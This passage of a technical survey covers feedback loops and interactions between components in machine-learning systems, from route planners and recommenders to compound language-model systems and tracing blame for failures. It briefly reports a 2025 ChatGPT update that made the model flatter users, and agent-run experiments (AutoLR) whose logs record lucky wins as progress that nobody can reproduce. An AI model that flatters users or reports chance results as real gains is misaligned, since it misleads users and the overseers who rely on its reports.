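Route planning, an example from *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), shows how predictions can defeat themselves. A planner forecasts a jam, drivers avoid the road, and the jam does not form. Suppose a road has a delay of 30 minutes when nobody sees a forecast, and each minute of forecast delay removes k minutes of actual delay:

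actual delay = 30 − k × forecast.

With k = 0.5, a forecast of 30 minutes produces a delay of 15. The retrained planner forecasts 15, which produces a delay of 22.5. The next delay is 18.75, and the forecast and delay eventually both settle at 20. With k = 1, the forecast alternates between 30 and 0 indefinitely.

The general condition for settling is

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, the most the distribution can move per unit change in the weights. The curvature γ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss bends upwards around its lowest point. The smoothness constant β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the weights or the data change. If the condition holds, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the single stable point by at most εβ/γ. For the planner, with squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal and ε is k, so the condition is k < 1.

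Perdomo and colleagues also proved that retraining can fail to settle if any one of the assumptions is dropped. In one of their counterexamples, the loss has no curvature, and the model's parameter flips between 1 and −1 no matter how weakly the data respond to the model. They then simulated loan applicants who change details such as their number of open credit lines to get a better score. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants changed their details only slightly, and diverged when they changed them a lot.

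A stable model need not be the most accurate one. Suppose 70% of one group of borrowers and 30% of another would default if the bank made no forecasts. The bank charges more to people it expects to default. Each group's default rate then moves away from 50% by a tenth of the gap between its forecast and 50%. The stable model forecasts 72.2% and 27.8%, which match the resulting default rates. But the model with the lowest squared error forecasts 75% and 25%. Its forecasts are slightly wrong, but they move the default rates further from 50%, which makes defaults easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two models are close together when the data respond weakly to the forecasts and the loss is well behaved.

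These results are harder to apply to large systems. They assume that the same model always produces the same data, but customers' behavior can also depend on how a company treated them last year. The loss of a large neural network also lacks the required curvature with respect to its weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) partly addresses these problems by letting the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its weights. According to *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025), most later research has also looked for stable models, because finding the most accurate one requires much stricter conditions.

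De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, think that looking for an equilibrium is a mistake. They also object to calling feedback loops "debt", because the word suggests that a team could pay them off. One of their examples is a system that predicts which HIV patients will drop out of care. Clinics contact those patients, and the next model is trained on records that include the results. The paper draws on fifteen years of work with governments and offers no measurements of its own, but the example is persuasive because a clinic could break this loop only if it stopped acting on the predictions.

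### Loops between separate systems

Sculley and colleagues' main example of a hidden loop is a web page on which one system chooses products and another chooses reviews. Suppose that out of every 100 visitors, 10 click on a product and 10 on a review. The product team releases a better model, and product clicks rise to 14 while review clicks fall to 7. The review team sees its clicks fall although it has changed nothing. It retrains its model, which learns to show angrier reviews. These win back some clicks but put some visitors off the products. Product clicks then drop too, and neither team can explain its drop from its own records.

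Two systems that control different parts of a web page can affect each other without exchanging any data, because visitors have limited attention and react to the whole page. Each system may meet its interface perfectly, and an engineer who inspects only one system's inputs, outputs and code will not find the cause of a change in its behavior. Sculley and colleagues add that such a loop can join systems in different companies. If two investment firms each use a model to predict share prices, an improvement or a bug in one model can change the prices on which the other firm trades.

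Analysing each system separately can give the wrong answer about the pair. Suppose two firms offer route planners to different drivers on the road described above, and each planner alone would have k = 0.6. Either firm could correctly prove that its planner, used alone, settles at a forecast of 18.75 minutes. With both in use, the delay is 30 minutes minus 0.6 times the sum of the two forecasts. If both start by forecasting 30 minutes and retrain every night, the road clears, both planners then forecast no delay, and the full 30-minute delay returns the next day.

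*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes similar difficulties in the system that places advertisements on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The system scores each advertisement by multiplying the advertiser's bid by an estimated click probability. Advertisements that exceed a minimum score can appear above the search results, and the others go to the less noticeable sidebar. The group asked what would happen if the click model considered the top advertisement when estimating clicks on the second.

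In three hours of data, people clicked on the second advertisement on 7.5% of pages where the top one had a high estimated click rate and 6.2% of pages where it had a low one. But the pattern reversed when the group separated the pages by the second advertisement's own estimate. People then clicked on the second advertisement less often when the top one had a high estimate. The rates were 4.8% against 5.1% where the second advertisement's estimate was low, and 15.6% against 18.1% where it was high. An attractive top advertisement therefore seems to take clicks from the one below. A model that learned this would probably be more accurate, and would lower its estimates for second advertisements on commercial searches. More of them would then drop to the sidebar, and Bing would probably lose clicks and money. This forecast is based on 4,000 pages, and the group warned that unknown factors could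 reverse it.

Resetting the minimum score might repair that loss, but no one could predict from the data where the system would end up. Users who see too many irrelevant advertisements also learn to ignore them, and advertisers change their bids when their returns change. Bottou and colleagues note that these reactions add up over weeks, while the system serves thousands of pages a second.

### Recommender systems in simulation and in use

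Research on feedback loops has focused most on recommender systems, which choose videos, songs or products for each user, and much of it uses simulation. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), simulated users behaved more alike as the system retrained on choices it had influenced. Users whose behaviour became most like other people's tended to lose the most utility.

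Later simulations make that result less certain. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) used largely the same set-up but measured similarity slightly differently, and two of its recommenders made users less alike than an ideal recommender with complete information about their tastes did. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) found that correcting for the loop made users more varied in one simulated setting and less varied in another. A simulation can show that a loop can produce an effect, but its size and even its direction depend on how the programmers model people.

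Field experiments avoid that problem. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed one that a large Chinese short-video platform ran in spring 2022. For a week, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform gave a small ranking boost to videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. The boost applied to a randomly chosen tenth of users and ended for each user once one of these videos had appeared. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

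The reminders increased late-night use by 14.75% that week and total use by 2.18%. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign. The mix of videos also shifted toward games and sport and away from cars and current affairs. Luo and colleagues attribute this to forced exploration. The system had rarely shown some users celebrity videos, so it had little evidence that they would like them. The boost provided that evidence, and the system changed its recommendations.

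The random assignment is strong evidence that the campaign raised usage. The reason usage rose is less certain, because the researchers inferred the system's learning from changes in people's feeds. Users also watched a larger share of the videos they were offered, which could reflect better recommendations or a change in taste. A check on the boost alone would have shown it working as designed, since 18.5% of the treated group received a reminder and only 2.3% of the others did.

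*Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) reports that ordinary tests at the games company Roblox can understate the value of a new component. A company usually tests a model on a small group of users while the old model serves everyone else, so the old model determines which items are popular and supplies most of the training data. A new thumbnail format showed no significant benefit in tests before its launch but a consistent gain afterwards, possibly because creators had redesigned their images to suit it. Changes to ranking models also did better after launch than before. The paper gives no figures, and the effects of other changes are harder to rule out in comparisons made after a launch.

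The output of language models can also create feedback loops. A chatbot that learns from its users' ratings is in a direct loop, and in 2025 one such update made ChatGPT flatter its users. *AutoLR* (2026) describes a different loop, in which AI agents propose and test changes to a recommender and use past results to choose the next trials. Each winning change becomes part of the baseline for later comparisons. When a change wins by luck, the baseline shifts and the log contains progress that nobody can reproduce. The system completed 1,586 evaluations. If none of the changes had helped and each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, about 79 would have passed. People still decide which changes go to live tests and full release, which limits the damage, but the lucky wins remain in the agents' records.

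### What randomisation and held-out traffic can restore

Random choices break the link between a model's predictions and the data it collects. They also let engineers estimate the effect of a change before making it. Suppose the shop showed its second lamp to a random 5% of visitors and wants to estimate the result of showing it to half. It can count each visit with the second lamp ten times (50/5) and each visit with the first about 0.53 times (50/95), then take the average.

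At Bing, Bottou and colleagues multiplied the minimum score for prominent advertisements by a random factor, usually between 0.52 and 1.74, on 22 million pages over five weeks. By reweighting the data from those pages, they estimated the results of using other minimums. They then tested minimums about 18% lower on a separate set of pages, and the measured results closely matched the estimates. The randomisation slightly increased the number of prominent advertisements but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

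Each estimate shows only how the system would have performed if users and advertisers had not reacted, which is less than the engineers would like to know. Bing could assign users to groups at random, but every auction involves several advertisers, so the same advertisers would appear in both groups. Bottou and colleagues thought it was probably impossible to control for users' and advertisers' reactions at once.

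Held-out traffic is a group of users whose data a model does not directly influence. The shop could show 1% of visitors products chosen without the click model, then train or test new models on their clicks. With a million visits a month, that gives 10,000 visits, enough to measure a 5% click rate to within about 0.4 percentage points. Spread over a thousand products, however, that is ten showings each, far too few to judge any of them. These visitors also still see reviews, prices and product descriptions that other people have changed in response to the model.

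The shop could randomly assign visitors to the old or new version of each system on the page with products and reviews, creating four groups. Comparing them would show whether the two improvements help or hurt each other, provided the effects stay within each visitor's own session. If the review model retrains on clicks from all four groups, each group's clicks will affect the others' results. Zheng and Zhao suggest training each version only on data from its own group, with equal traffic, but warn that this can be too expensive at scale. A cheaper option is to give the new version half the traffic before a full launch and see whether its advantage grows.

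Predicting how a whole market will react requires assumptions as well as experiments. Bottou and colleagues proposed estimating what a click is worth to each advertiser and using that to calculate how advertisers would adjust their bids after a very small change to the system. The method assumes that advertisers bid in their own interests. It cannot predict the effects of a large change, or whether such a change would attract advertisers whose bids are currently too low for their ads to appear.

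## Experiments that fix one component and measure the whole

In a live system, people react to a change while engineers are still measuring it. Researchers can avoid this by changing one component, rerunning the whole system on the same fixed set of test cases, and comparing the results.

### Correcting a captioning system by hand

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2017), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues fixed individual components of a system that captions photographs and measured the effect on the whole system. Its three components were trained separately on the same captioned photographs. A visual detector picks words that might describe the photograph from a 1,000-word vocabulary and scores each one. A language model, which does not receive the photograph, turns the words into 500 likely captions. A reranker then compares the captions with the photograph and picks one.

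Building a better component takes a lot of engineering, so the group paid online workers to imitate one. For the detector, workers added words for things it had missed and removed words for things that were not there. For the language model, they struck out captions that were ungrammatical or made no sense. For the reranker, they chose the best of its ten highest-ranked captions. The group put the corrected output back into the system, ran the later components without retraining them, and asked workers to rate the final caption. A caption counted as satisfactory if most raters gave it at least 4 out of 5. The results for 1,000 photographs were:

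| Component corrected by hand | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

Correcting any one component helped. The three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, and correcting everything together gained 29.1, so on average the fixes did not reduce one another's gains. This is close to what an engineer would hope for from an ordinary modular program.

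The system's designers had wrongly expected improvements to the detector to matter more than improvements to the reranker. The experiment cost $1,850, which is cheap if it stops a team from spending months on the wrong component. However, the ranking of the components depends partly on what the workers could do. They could remove bad captions from the language model's output but could not write better ones, so 59.3% probably understates the value of a better language model. The reranker's figure was also limited, because most workers found no suitable caption among the ten for 19.2% of the photographs, and better ranking could not have helped there.

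The effect of correcting the detector depended on the type of word. Correcting only the objects raised the share of satisfactory captions to 69.1%, slightly more than correcting objects and activities together. Correcting only the activities lowered it to 57.1%, a loss of seven captions in a thousand compared with the uncorrected system. Disagreement among raters could explain that loss, but Nushi and colleagues also found a plausible cause. Even with the right activity on its list, the language model often failed to write a sensible sentence about it, and produced phrases such as "a woman holding an office".

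One photograph shows a teddy bear with glasses and a keyboard. The detector wrongly listed "computer", and the system's caption put the bear on top of a computer. Workers removed "computer", and every word that belonged in the picture received a score of 1. Kästner and colleagues, who retell the case, report that this raised the score for "glasses" from 0.63. The corrected list led to a worse caption, which gave the glasses to a person holding the bear, although the photograph shows no person. Nushi and colleagues explain that this happened because the language model rated a bear wearing glasses as unlikely.

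Another caption described a blender on top of a cake, in a photograph without a blender. The detector had listed "blender" with a score of only 0.57. The language model had built an implausible sentence around the word and ranked that sentence 108th of 500. The reranker, which had the photograph, chose it anyway. In the tax calculator, you can tell from the law which component made the mistake. Here each component did something questionable and could have prevented the result, so there is no fact about which one was at fault. Engineers can still find out which repair would help most by trying each one.

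Nushi and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from captions that had been unsatisfactory, and that some fixes slightly lowered the ratings of captions that had been good. Part of that decline may be chance, because captions selected for high ratings tend to get lower ones when rated again. The teddy bear example shows that some of the harm is real. Since nobody retrained the later components, the experiment cannot show how much of the harm would have remained after retraining.

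### Better depth estimates and worse detection

The online workers supplied nearly perfect output. Wu and colleagues tested a more ordinary upgrade. They replaced one model with a slightly better one in a system that could form part of a self-driving car, then retrained the downstream models, as their definition of self-defeating improvement requires.

The system looks at the road through two cameras mounted side by side. A depth model estimates each point's disparity, which is how far the point shifts between the two pictures. Nearby points shift more than distant ones, and

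distance = C / disparity,

where C depends on the cameras. Suppose C is 400. A point 10 metres away then shifts by 40 pixels, and a point 40 metres away shifts by 10. If the model underestimates both shifts by one pixel, it places the near point at 10.3 metres and the far one at 44.4. The same error in disparity therefore matters much more for distant objects.

The old depth model had learned to minimise errors in distance, and the new one learned to minimise errors in disparity. On the depth model's test, which measured disparity, the average error fell from 1.28 to 1.21. Software converted the disparities into a three-dimensional cloud of points, from which other models detected cars and pedestrians. Wu and colleagues tried two detector designs, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, and scored them by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a detector finds more of the real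 objects with fewer false alarms.

| Detection task | Old depth model | New depth model | True depths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Most cars in the data were fairly far away. Beyond 20 metres, the new model's disparity error was about 1.2, compared with about 1.1 for the old one, so the car detectors received less accurate disparity estimates for most cars.

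The pedestrian result is more surprising, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new depth model was more accurate. Wu and colleagues suspected that training on distant pedestrians, whose point clouds were now noisier, had made it harder for the detectors to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they retrained the detectors on nearby pedestrians only, the new depth model gave better results than the old one with both designs, scoring 34.20 against 30.53 with Point-RCNN and 46.14 against 44.10 with Frustum PointNet.

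This supports the diagnosis, but the repair did less than it seems to. Point-RCNN scored 34.42 with the old depth model and the original training data, and 34.20 with the better depth model and the new training set. Restricting the training data had lowered its score with the old depth model by about four points, so much of the apparent reversal comes from a weaker starting point. Frustum PointNet did gain, from 43.02 to 46.14.

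Testing with a perfect component can mislead. The column for true depths shows that every detector would gain between 19 and 28 points, so engineers running a test like the captioning experiment would have decided to work on the depth model. That would be a good decision in the long run, but their first step would have made car detection worse.

The published scores have no margins of error, and a one-point drop in car detection is small. The drop is still fairly believable because both designs lost about a point, and did again when the group scored the detections as seen from above. The large pedestrian loss appeared with only one design. The upgrade counted as an improvement only because the depth model's test measured disparity. If the test had measured errors in distance, which the old model had learned to minimise, the team might never have released the new one.

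Engineers can reduce this problem by testing a component on what matters downstream. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) proposes scoring a car's object detector by how much its mistakes affect the planned route. When people compared detectors' outputs for the same scene, they agreed with this score significantly more often than with the standard ones. But according to a survey, *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), benchmarks for models that predict other road users' movements still typically assume idealised perception and ignore how the planner uses the predictions.

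### More accurate models with new mistakes

Wu and colleagues could retrain the detectors. Often the consumer of a model's output is a person, or ordinary code that nobody thinks to revise. Software engineers call an update backward compatible if programs that relied on the old version still work with the new one. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, applied the idea to models with the score

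compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right.

A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors. The group tested whether new errors matter with an online game in which workers sorted objects into defective and not defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice lost 16. Workers could also get a perfect answer by giving up the reward for that round. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a worker who always accepted its advice would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To earn money, workers had to learn when Marvin was wrong. It might, for example, be wrong about blue squares and right about everything else.

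Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. When its remaining errors were a subset of the old ones, such as errors on small blue squares, workers earned more than they would have without an update. When the update introduced new errors, they earned less than workers whose Marvin never improved, because they had to relearn when to trust it.

A worker who accepts Marvin's advice on everything except blue squares earns 3.2 cents a round with the old Marvin. If the new errors all fall on other objects, a worker who keeps following that rule accepts correct advice in 65% of rounds and wrong advice in 15%, and earns 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents a round. The workers had adapted to Marvin's mistakes much as the shop's ranking model adapted to the halved predictions, and in time they recovered by adapting again.

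Bansal and colleagues also looked at three realistic prediction tasks: whether a convict will reoffend, whether a hospital patient will die and whether a borrower will fail to repay. For each, they trained one model on 200 examples and its replacement on 5,000. The replacement was better every time, but its compatibility, the share of the old model's correct predictions that it also got right, ranged from 40% to 76%. A model trained on 200 examples is a weak starting point, so most real updates should be less disruptive.

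Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, found that retraining even a simple model with a new random seed changes some of its answers, as it does with large image classifiers. They trained a credit-risk model repeatedly on identical data. Accuracy stayed at about 70.5%, but each new copy failed on about one in 18 of the cases the previous copy had got right. These newly failed cases differed from one pair of copies to the next, and over many pairs they came from a pool of about 800, or 40% of the test set. An engineer could therefore guess which kinds of case were at risk, but not which ones the next retraining would break.

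Srivastava and colleagues' main example is a program that reads receipts and passes the text to a fraud filter. The filter is ordinary code with a list of fake company names, such as "G00gle" with two zeros and "Nlke" with a lower-case L in place of the i. The receipt reader's owners retrain it on five times as much data, in which people have often confused zeros with the letter o, and i with l. They simulated this by swapping a quarter of the labels for those characters.

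Average accuracy on single characters rose from 64% to 77%. Compatibility was 89%, so out of every 100 characters the new reader gained about 20 that the old one had missed and lost about 7 that it had read correctly. Most of the losses were on characters the filter needs. Accuracy on the digit zero dropped from 89% to 10%, and on lower-case L from 77% to 17%. Assuming the filter catches a name only if the reader gets every character right, the chance of missing "Nlke" rose from 55% to 86%. Accuracy also fell on the letter Z, from 79% to 21%, even though nobody had mislabelled it.

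As with the captions, the average improved while particular cases got worse, but here the cases that got worse were the ones that mattered to the consumer. The example is deliberately unfavourable, since the group chose which labels to corrupt and calculated the filter's misses from character accuracies instead of running it on receipts. The old reader was also not good enough for the job. Srivastava and colleagues caution that incompatibility on a test set may do no harm in practice, because the affected cases may rarely come up.

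Checking accuracy for each category does not always reveal such losses. In another of the group's experiments, a model judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and the new training data contained wrong labels for reviews of comedies. At some levels of label noise, accuracy rose for both positive and negative reviews but fell for reviews of comedies. Comparing the two versions case by case reveals the loss even if no engineer thinks to check comedies.

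Later research has confirmed the pattern in newer models. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that image classifiers are most likely to lose correct answers when an update adds categories. Engineers can penalise new errors during training, but this usually lowers accuracy somewhat. Sheng and Lu measured the right answers that language models lose in updates, and tried to save them by having the old version handle the 10% of requests that looked riskiest. In three trials, the better of two warning signals caught between 29% and 40% of the lost answers. Overall accuracy clearly rose in only one trial, by 1.8 points, because the old version also gets wrong many questions that the new one would have answered correctly. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, which a company could not do in live use.

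### Failures with one component to blame

Driving simulators offer a better test of whether engineers can trace failures, because the simulator holds the true position of every object. In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a driving system with separate modules for perceiving objects, predicting their movements, planning a path and controlling the car. They judged each module's output against the input it had received. A planned path that passes through an object counts as the planner's error only if the planner's input indicated that the object would be there.

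Two existing testing programs had found 98 and 265 collisions. No single module was at fault in 47 of the 98 and 190 of the 265, usually because several modules had made errors before the crash. Wang and colleagues excluded these collisions as poor candidates for repair. When only one module had erred, replacing its output with the correct output prevented between 89% and 100% of collisions, depending on the module. This is a strong result, but it covers only collisions selected for having a single faulty module, which were a minority of those the two programs had found.

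The same study shows why faults accumulate unnoticed. The researchers added random errors to the output of one module at a time in 100 uneventful drives. Moderate errors caused a failure in only 6% of drives when added to perception, 15% when added to planning and 17% when added to prediction. The other modules usually compensated for the error. This makes the car safer, but it also means that a module can perform poorly for a long time without causing a crash that would draw attention to it.

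Random errors may also reduce a system's performance less than real ones. In *PRISM* (2026), an agent in a simulated environment completed 74% of its tasks with a perfect list of visible objects, 72% when a random fifth of the objects were missing and 64% when two-fifths were missing. With a real vision model, whose mistakes were systematic, it completed 62%. Engineers who add or remove random noise to estimate the effect of a better component may therefore overestimate or underestimate it.

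These repairs depend on being able to read and replace what components pass to each other. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar experiment on agents that follow written directions. Replacing the faulty output with the expected one repaired between 81% and 97% of failures. Repairs worked less well for perception, memory and planning than for the final decision, since early errors can spread to later steps. Nushi and colleagues' method needs components with clearly defined inputs and outputs that people can understand. Workers can correct a list of words, but they could not correct the vectors that Drexler expects models to exchange.

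Designers have reasons to give up readable connections between modules. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes modular driving systems as prone to compounding errors, lost information and modules with conflicting objectives. Training a single network instead would remove the depth model's mismatched objective, but it would also remove the separate depth estimate that Wu and colleagues used to find the mismatch.

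## Experiments on systems built from language models

Components in systems built from language models mostly communicate in text that engineers can read, whereas designers of driving systems are tempted to give up readable connections. An engineer can often replace a component by changing the name of the model it calls. This makes experiments on single components easy to run, and some of them give stronger evidence for separability than any experiment on the older systems.

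### A different model for each module

The strongest support comes from *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2025), which studied three designs. In self-refine, one call to a language model drafts an answer, a second criticises it and a third revises it. In debate, three calls propose answers and three more argue about which is right. In the third design, one call finds a task in a table and another solves it. Developers usually run every call on the same model. Chen and colleagues let each call use any of ten models and searched for the best combination.

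| System and task | Best single model throughout | Model chosen per module |
|---|---|---|
| Self-refine, predicting a program's output | 89% | 95% |
| Self-refine, using 20 to 30 given concepts in a paragraph | 75% | 84% |
| Debate, short factual questions | 21% | 28% |
| Debate, checking claims | 65% | 70% |
| Locate and solve, arithmetic in a table | 30% | 100% |
| Locate and solve, a second table task | 44% | 100% |

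The two largest gains come from synthetic tasks with 100 questions each, half of them held out for testing. On the other tasks, choosing a model for each module added between 5 and 9 points. Newer models now outperform all ten models, so the search method matters more than the scores.

A self-refine system with ten candidate models has 1,000 possible combinations, and a six-module debate has a million. Chen and colleagues improve one module at a time instead, which takes about 30 and 60 trials for one pass through the modules. They prove that this finds the best combination for the training questions if each question has only one best combination, if the system never does worse when a module does better, and if two further conditions hold:

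- The ranking of models for a module does not depend on the other modules. If model A finds the right row better than model B when GPT-4o does the solving, A must also be better whichever model does the solving.
- When a new model improves one module, no other module does worse.

A system that met all of this would come very close to being separable and independently correctable. The stereo-camera system did not meet it, since a better depth model made car detection worse. Chen and colleagues write that the two conditions "are not always satisfied in practice" and that their search still does well without them. The gains are only indirect evidence that the conditions hold, because a search can find a good combination without being guaranteed to find the best one.

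One of their examples shows how the first condition might fail. For the debate on factual questions, the search chose a different model for each of the three answering modules. On one question they answered 8, 3 and −18, and the debaters correctly settled on 3. When every module used GPT-4o, all three first answers were 8, so the debaters had no correct answer to choose from. A second copy of GPT-4o adds little to the first, so the best model for one answering module probably depends on the models in the other two, as it did for the spam filters that shared their errors.

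### A search that gets stuck

Each question in the arithmetic task comes with a table of 200 entries, all of the form "What is 48 + (10.9 > 10.11)?", and asks for the answer to the entry with a particular ID. The comparison is true and counts as 1, so the answer to this example is 49. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right entry but treated 10.9 as smaller than 10.11. Gemini 1.5 Pro got the sum right but often picked the wrong entry. Using Claude to find the entry and Gemini to solve it gave a perfect score.

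A greedy search, which changes one module's model whenever that raises the system's accuracy, can miss this combination. Chen and colleagues found that it got stuck with GPT-4o mini in both modules. Switching only the first module to Claude did not help, because GPT-4o mini still got the sum wrong, and neither did changing only the second module's model.

This resembles an improvement deadlock but is milder. If the first module is right with probability a and the second with probability b, and their errors are independent, the system is right with probability a × b. When b is 0, raising a from 0.1 to 1 changes nothing. Improving either module never lowers the system's accuracy, but a team that judges every change by that accuracy will reject both of the changes the system needs.

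Chen and colleagues solved this by having another language model judge each module separately, given the question, the correct final answer and the module's input and output. These assessments showed that Claude located entries well even when the final answer stayed wrong. With five candidate models, the search found the best of 25 combinations after trying 10. The task suits this approach because anyone can work out the correct output of each module, as with the tax return. The correct output is less clear for a module that criticises a draft.

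The experiment also leaves out half of the test for separability, which is to adjust the other components after a swap and measure again. Chen and colleagues did not rewrite the prompts for each new model, and their comparison with DSPy suggests that rewriting can matter a great deal. On the paragraph task, GPT-4o scored 44% with the ordinary prompts and 71% after DSPy tuned them, while the best model with untuned prompts scored 75%. On the code task, tuning raised GPT-4o's score only from 86% to 87%. An engineer who tries a new model with the old model's prompts could therefore badly underrate it on some tasks but not others.

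### Settings and formats that tie components together

Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026), in *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems*, varied both the models and the settings. One of their systems answers questions about short texts. A retriever fetches passages, and a small classifier called the router estimates whether the question is easy. Easy questions go to a small model on the company's own computer, and the rest go to a larger model with a fee for each call.

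Some effects did not depend on the rest of the system. Adding five passages raised F1, which measures the overlap between the answer's words and the correct ones, by 3.6 to 4.6 points for every pair of models tested. In a second system, which detects objects in drone video, one fast detector beat another by 4 to 6 points whichever larger detector assisted it, so an engineer could correctly choose the fast detector without considering the larger one.

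The best number of retrieved passages depended on how confident the router had to be before it used the small model. It was 5 when the router needed 90% confidence and 15 when it needed only 30%. Gravara and colleagues explain that the lower threshold leaves only the hardest questions for the larger model, and these benefit from more context. The value of retrieval also changed, from 2.3 points at the 90% threshold to 6.3 at 60% and 1.9 at 30%. A team that adjusts the router to save money therefore also changes the best setting for the retriever. The loss from leaving the old setting in place may be small, though. For the one pair of models whose results the paper describes across the whole range, accuracy hardly changed between 5 and 10 passages and fell only beyond that.

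A swap can also fail because the new model does not follow the format the surrounding program expects. *MASLab* (2025), a collection of systems made of several language models, describes an extreme case. In one framework, the model must name a set number of helpers in a fixed format. With the fairly small model Qwen-2.5-14B, format errors caused 22% of the failures on one set of questions and more than half on two others. These failures are easy to notice because the system produces no final answer.

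Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, tested how well a model fits its harness, the program that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. Over ten rounds, an AI agent rewrote the harness for a system that turns questions into database queries without breaking access rules. In some rounds the process also retrained the model or merged earlier versions of it. Su and colleagues then paired every harness with every saved version of the model and counted the turns in which the model called a missing tool or broke the required format. They rescaled the results so that the best pair scored 0 and the worst scored 1.

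The model saved in round 3 scored between 0.54 and 1.00 (lower is better) with the harnesses from rounds 4 to 9, so it looked like a version to discard. With the harness from round 10 it scored 0.02, and together they answered 80.85% of the questions correctly and safely, the best result of the run. This is evidence against separability, because no ranking of the model versions held for every harness. However, accuracy rose by less than four points over the ten rounds, and the rescaling makes small differences in error rates look large. On another task, Su and colleagues' method kept such errors to 0.22% of turns or fewer.

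### Finding the step that went wrong

When a system's components write to each other in English, an investigator might be able to find the mistake behind a failure by reading the log. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, using 184 failures of 127 multi-agent systems. The agents were language models that took turns to act, for instance by browsing the web or running code. An algorithm had assembled most of the systems, but one, Magentic-One, was a mature system that people had designed by hand.

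In this study, a step is a decisive error if correcting it, and letting the later steps follow from the correction, would turn the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the earliest counts. This is nearly the same as the test for analysability that replaces each component's output in turn, except that three experts judged the corrections by reading the logs. The work took them 84 hours, about 27 minutes a log. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own verdicts, and the three settled those by discussion.

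Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o. The best method for identifying agents named the right one in 53.5% of cases, and the best method for identifying steps found the right one in 14.2%. Reading the whole log at once worked better for agents, and reading it one step at a time worked better for steps. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method found the right step occasionally at best.

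A team that acted on each of these verdicts separately would often repair an agent that had not made the decisive error. The verdicts were more useful in aggregate. In the Magentic-One logs, all three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault. That may be enough for a team deciding what to work on next, which was also the purpose of the captioning experiment.

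Later methods find the step more often, as these results on the same logs show:

| Method | Short logs (about 9 steps) | Long logs (about 52 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 19% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time, given the correct answer | 26% | 7% |
| GPT-5 with DCFA | 48% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with DCFA | 53% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whole log at once | 22% | 10% |
| Small model trained by Su and colleagues | 45% | 29% |

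In *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model maps which steps depend on which, then estimates how much correcting each suspect step would have changed the outcome. Su and colleagues instead trained a 9-billion-weight model, together with its harness, on thousands of other failures. That system also identified the right agent in 68% of the long logs.

Most of the progress came from these methods rather than from newer models. GPT-5 found only 3% of the steps in long logs when it read each log in one go, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, found 10%. The comparison leaves out the strongest closed models of late 2026, which may do better.

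### Whether one step is to blame

Low scores might mean that the judges are poor, or that many failures have no single cause. One of Wang and colleagues' examples suggests the second explanation. Three agents had to find a missing character in a program written in Unlambda, an obscure language. At step 8, the web agent returned an incomplete description of the language. At step 9, the coordinating agent passed it on without checking. At step 12, a third agent made up a solution, and the system answered "k" when the correct character was a backtick.

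DCFA selected step 12 as the decisive error because a language model estimated that correcting it would help most. Wang and colleagues had to widen the definition of a decisive error to allow this, because they think some failures have no single correction that fully repairs them. The team cannot tell from the log whether to improve the web agent, make the coordinator check what it receives or stop the third agent from guessing. To find out, they would have to try the repairs and rerun the system, which DCFA does not do. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites other researchers who argue that labelling a single step is often a badly posed problem.

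People tend to agree about which step was critical, at least in shorter runs. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators each labelled 486 failed runs. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.91 for customer-service runs that averaged 29 steps and 0.67 for programming runs that averaged 120. In about 8% of the programming runs, no two annotators chose the same label. These results support the claim that small systems are analysable, but weaken it for large ones. However, the annotators may agree on a step because it is the first obvious mistake, and the labels do not establish that the run would have succeeded if that step had been corrected.

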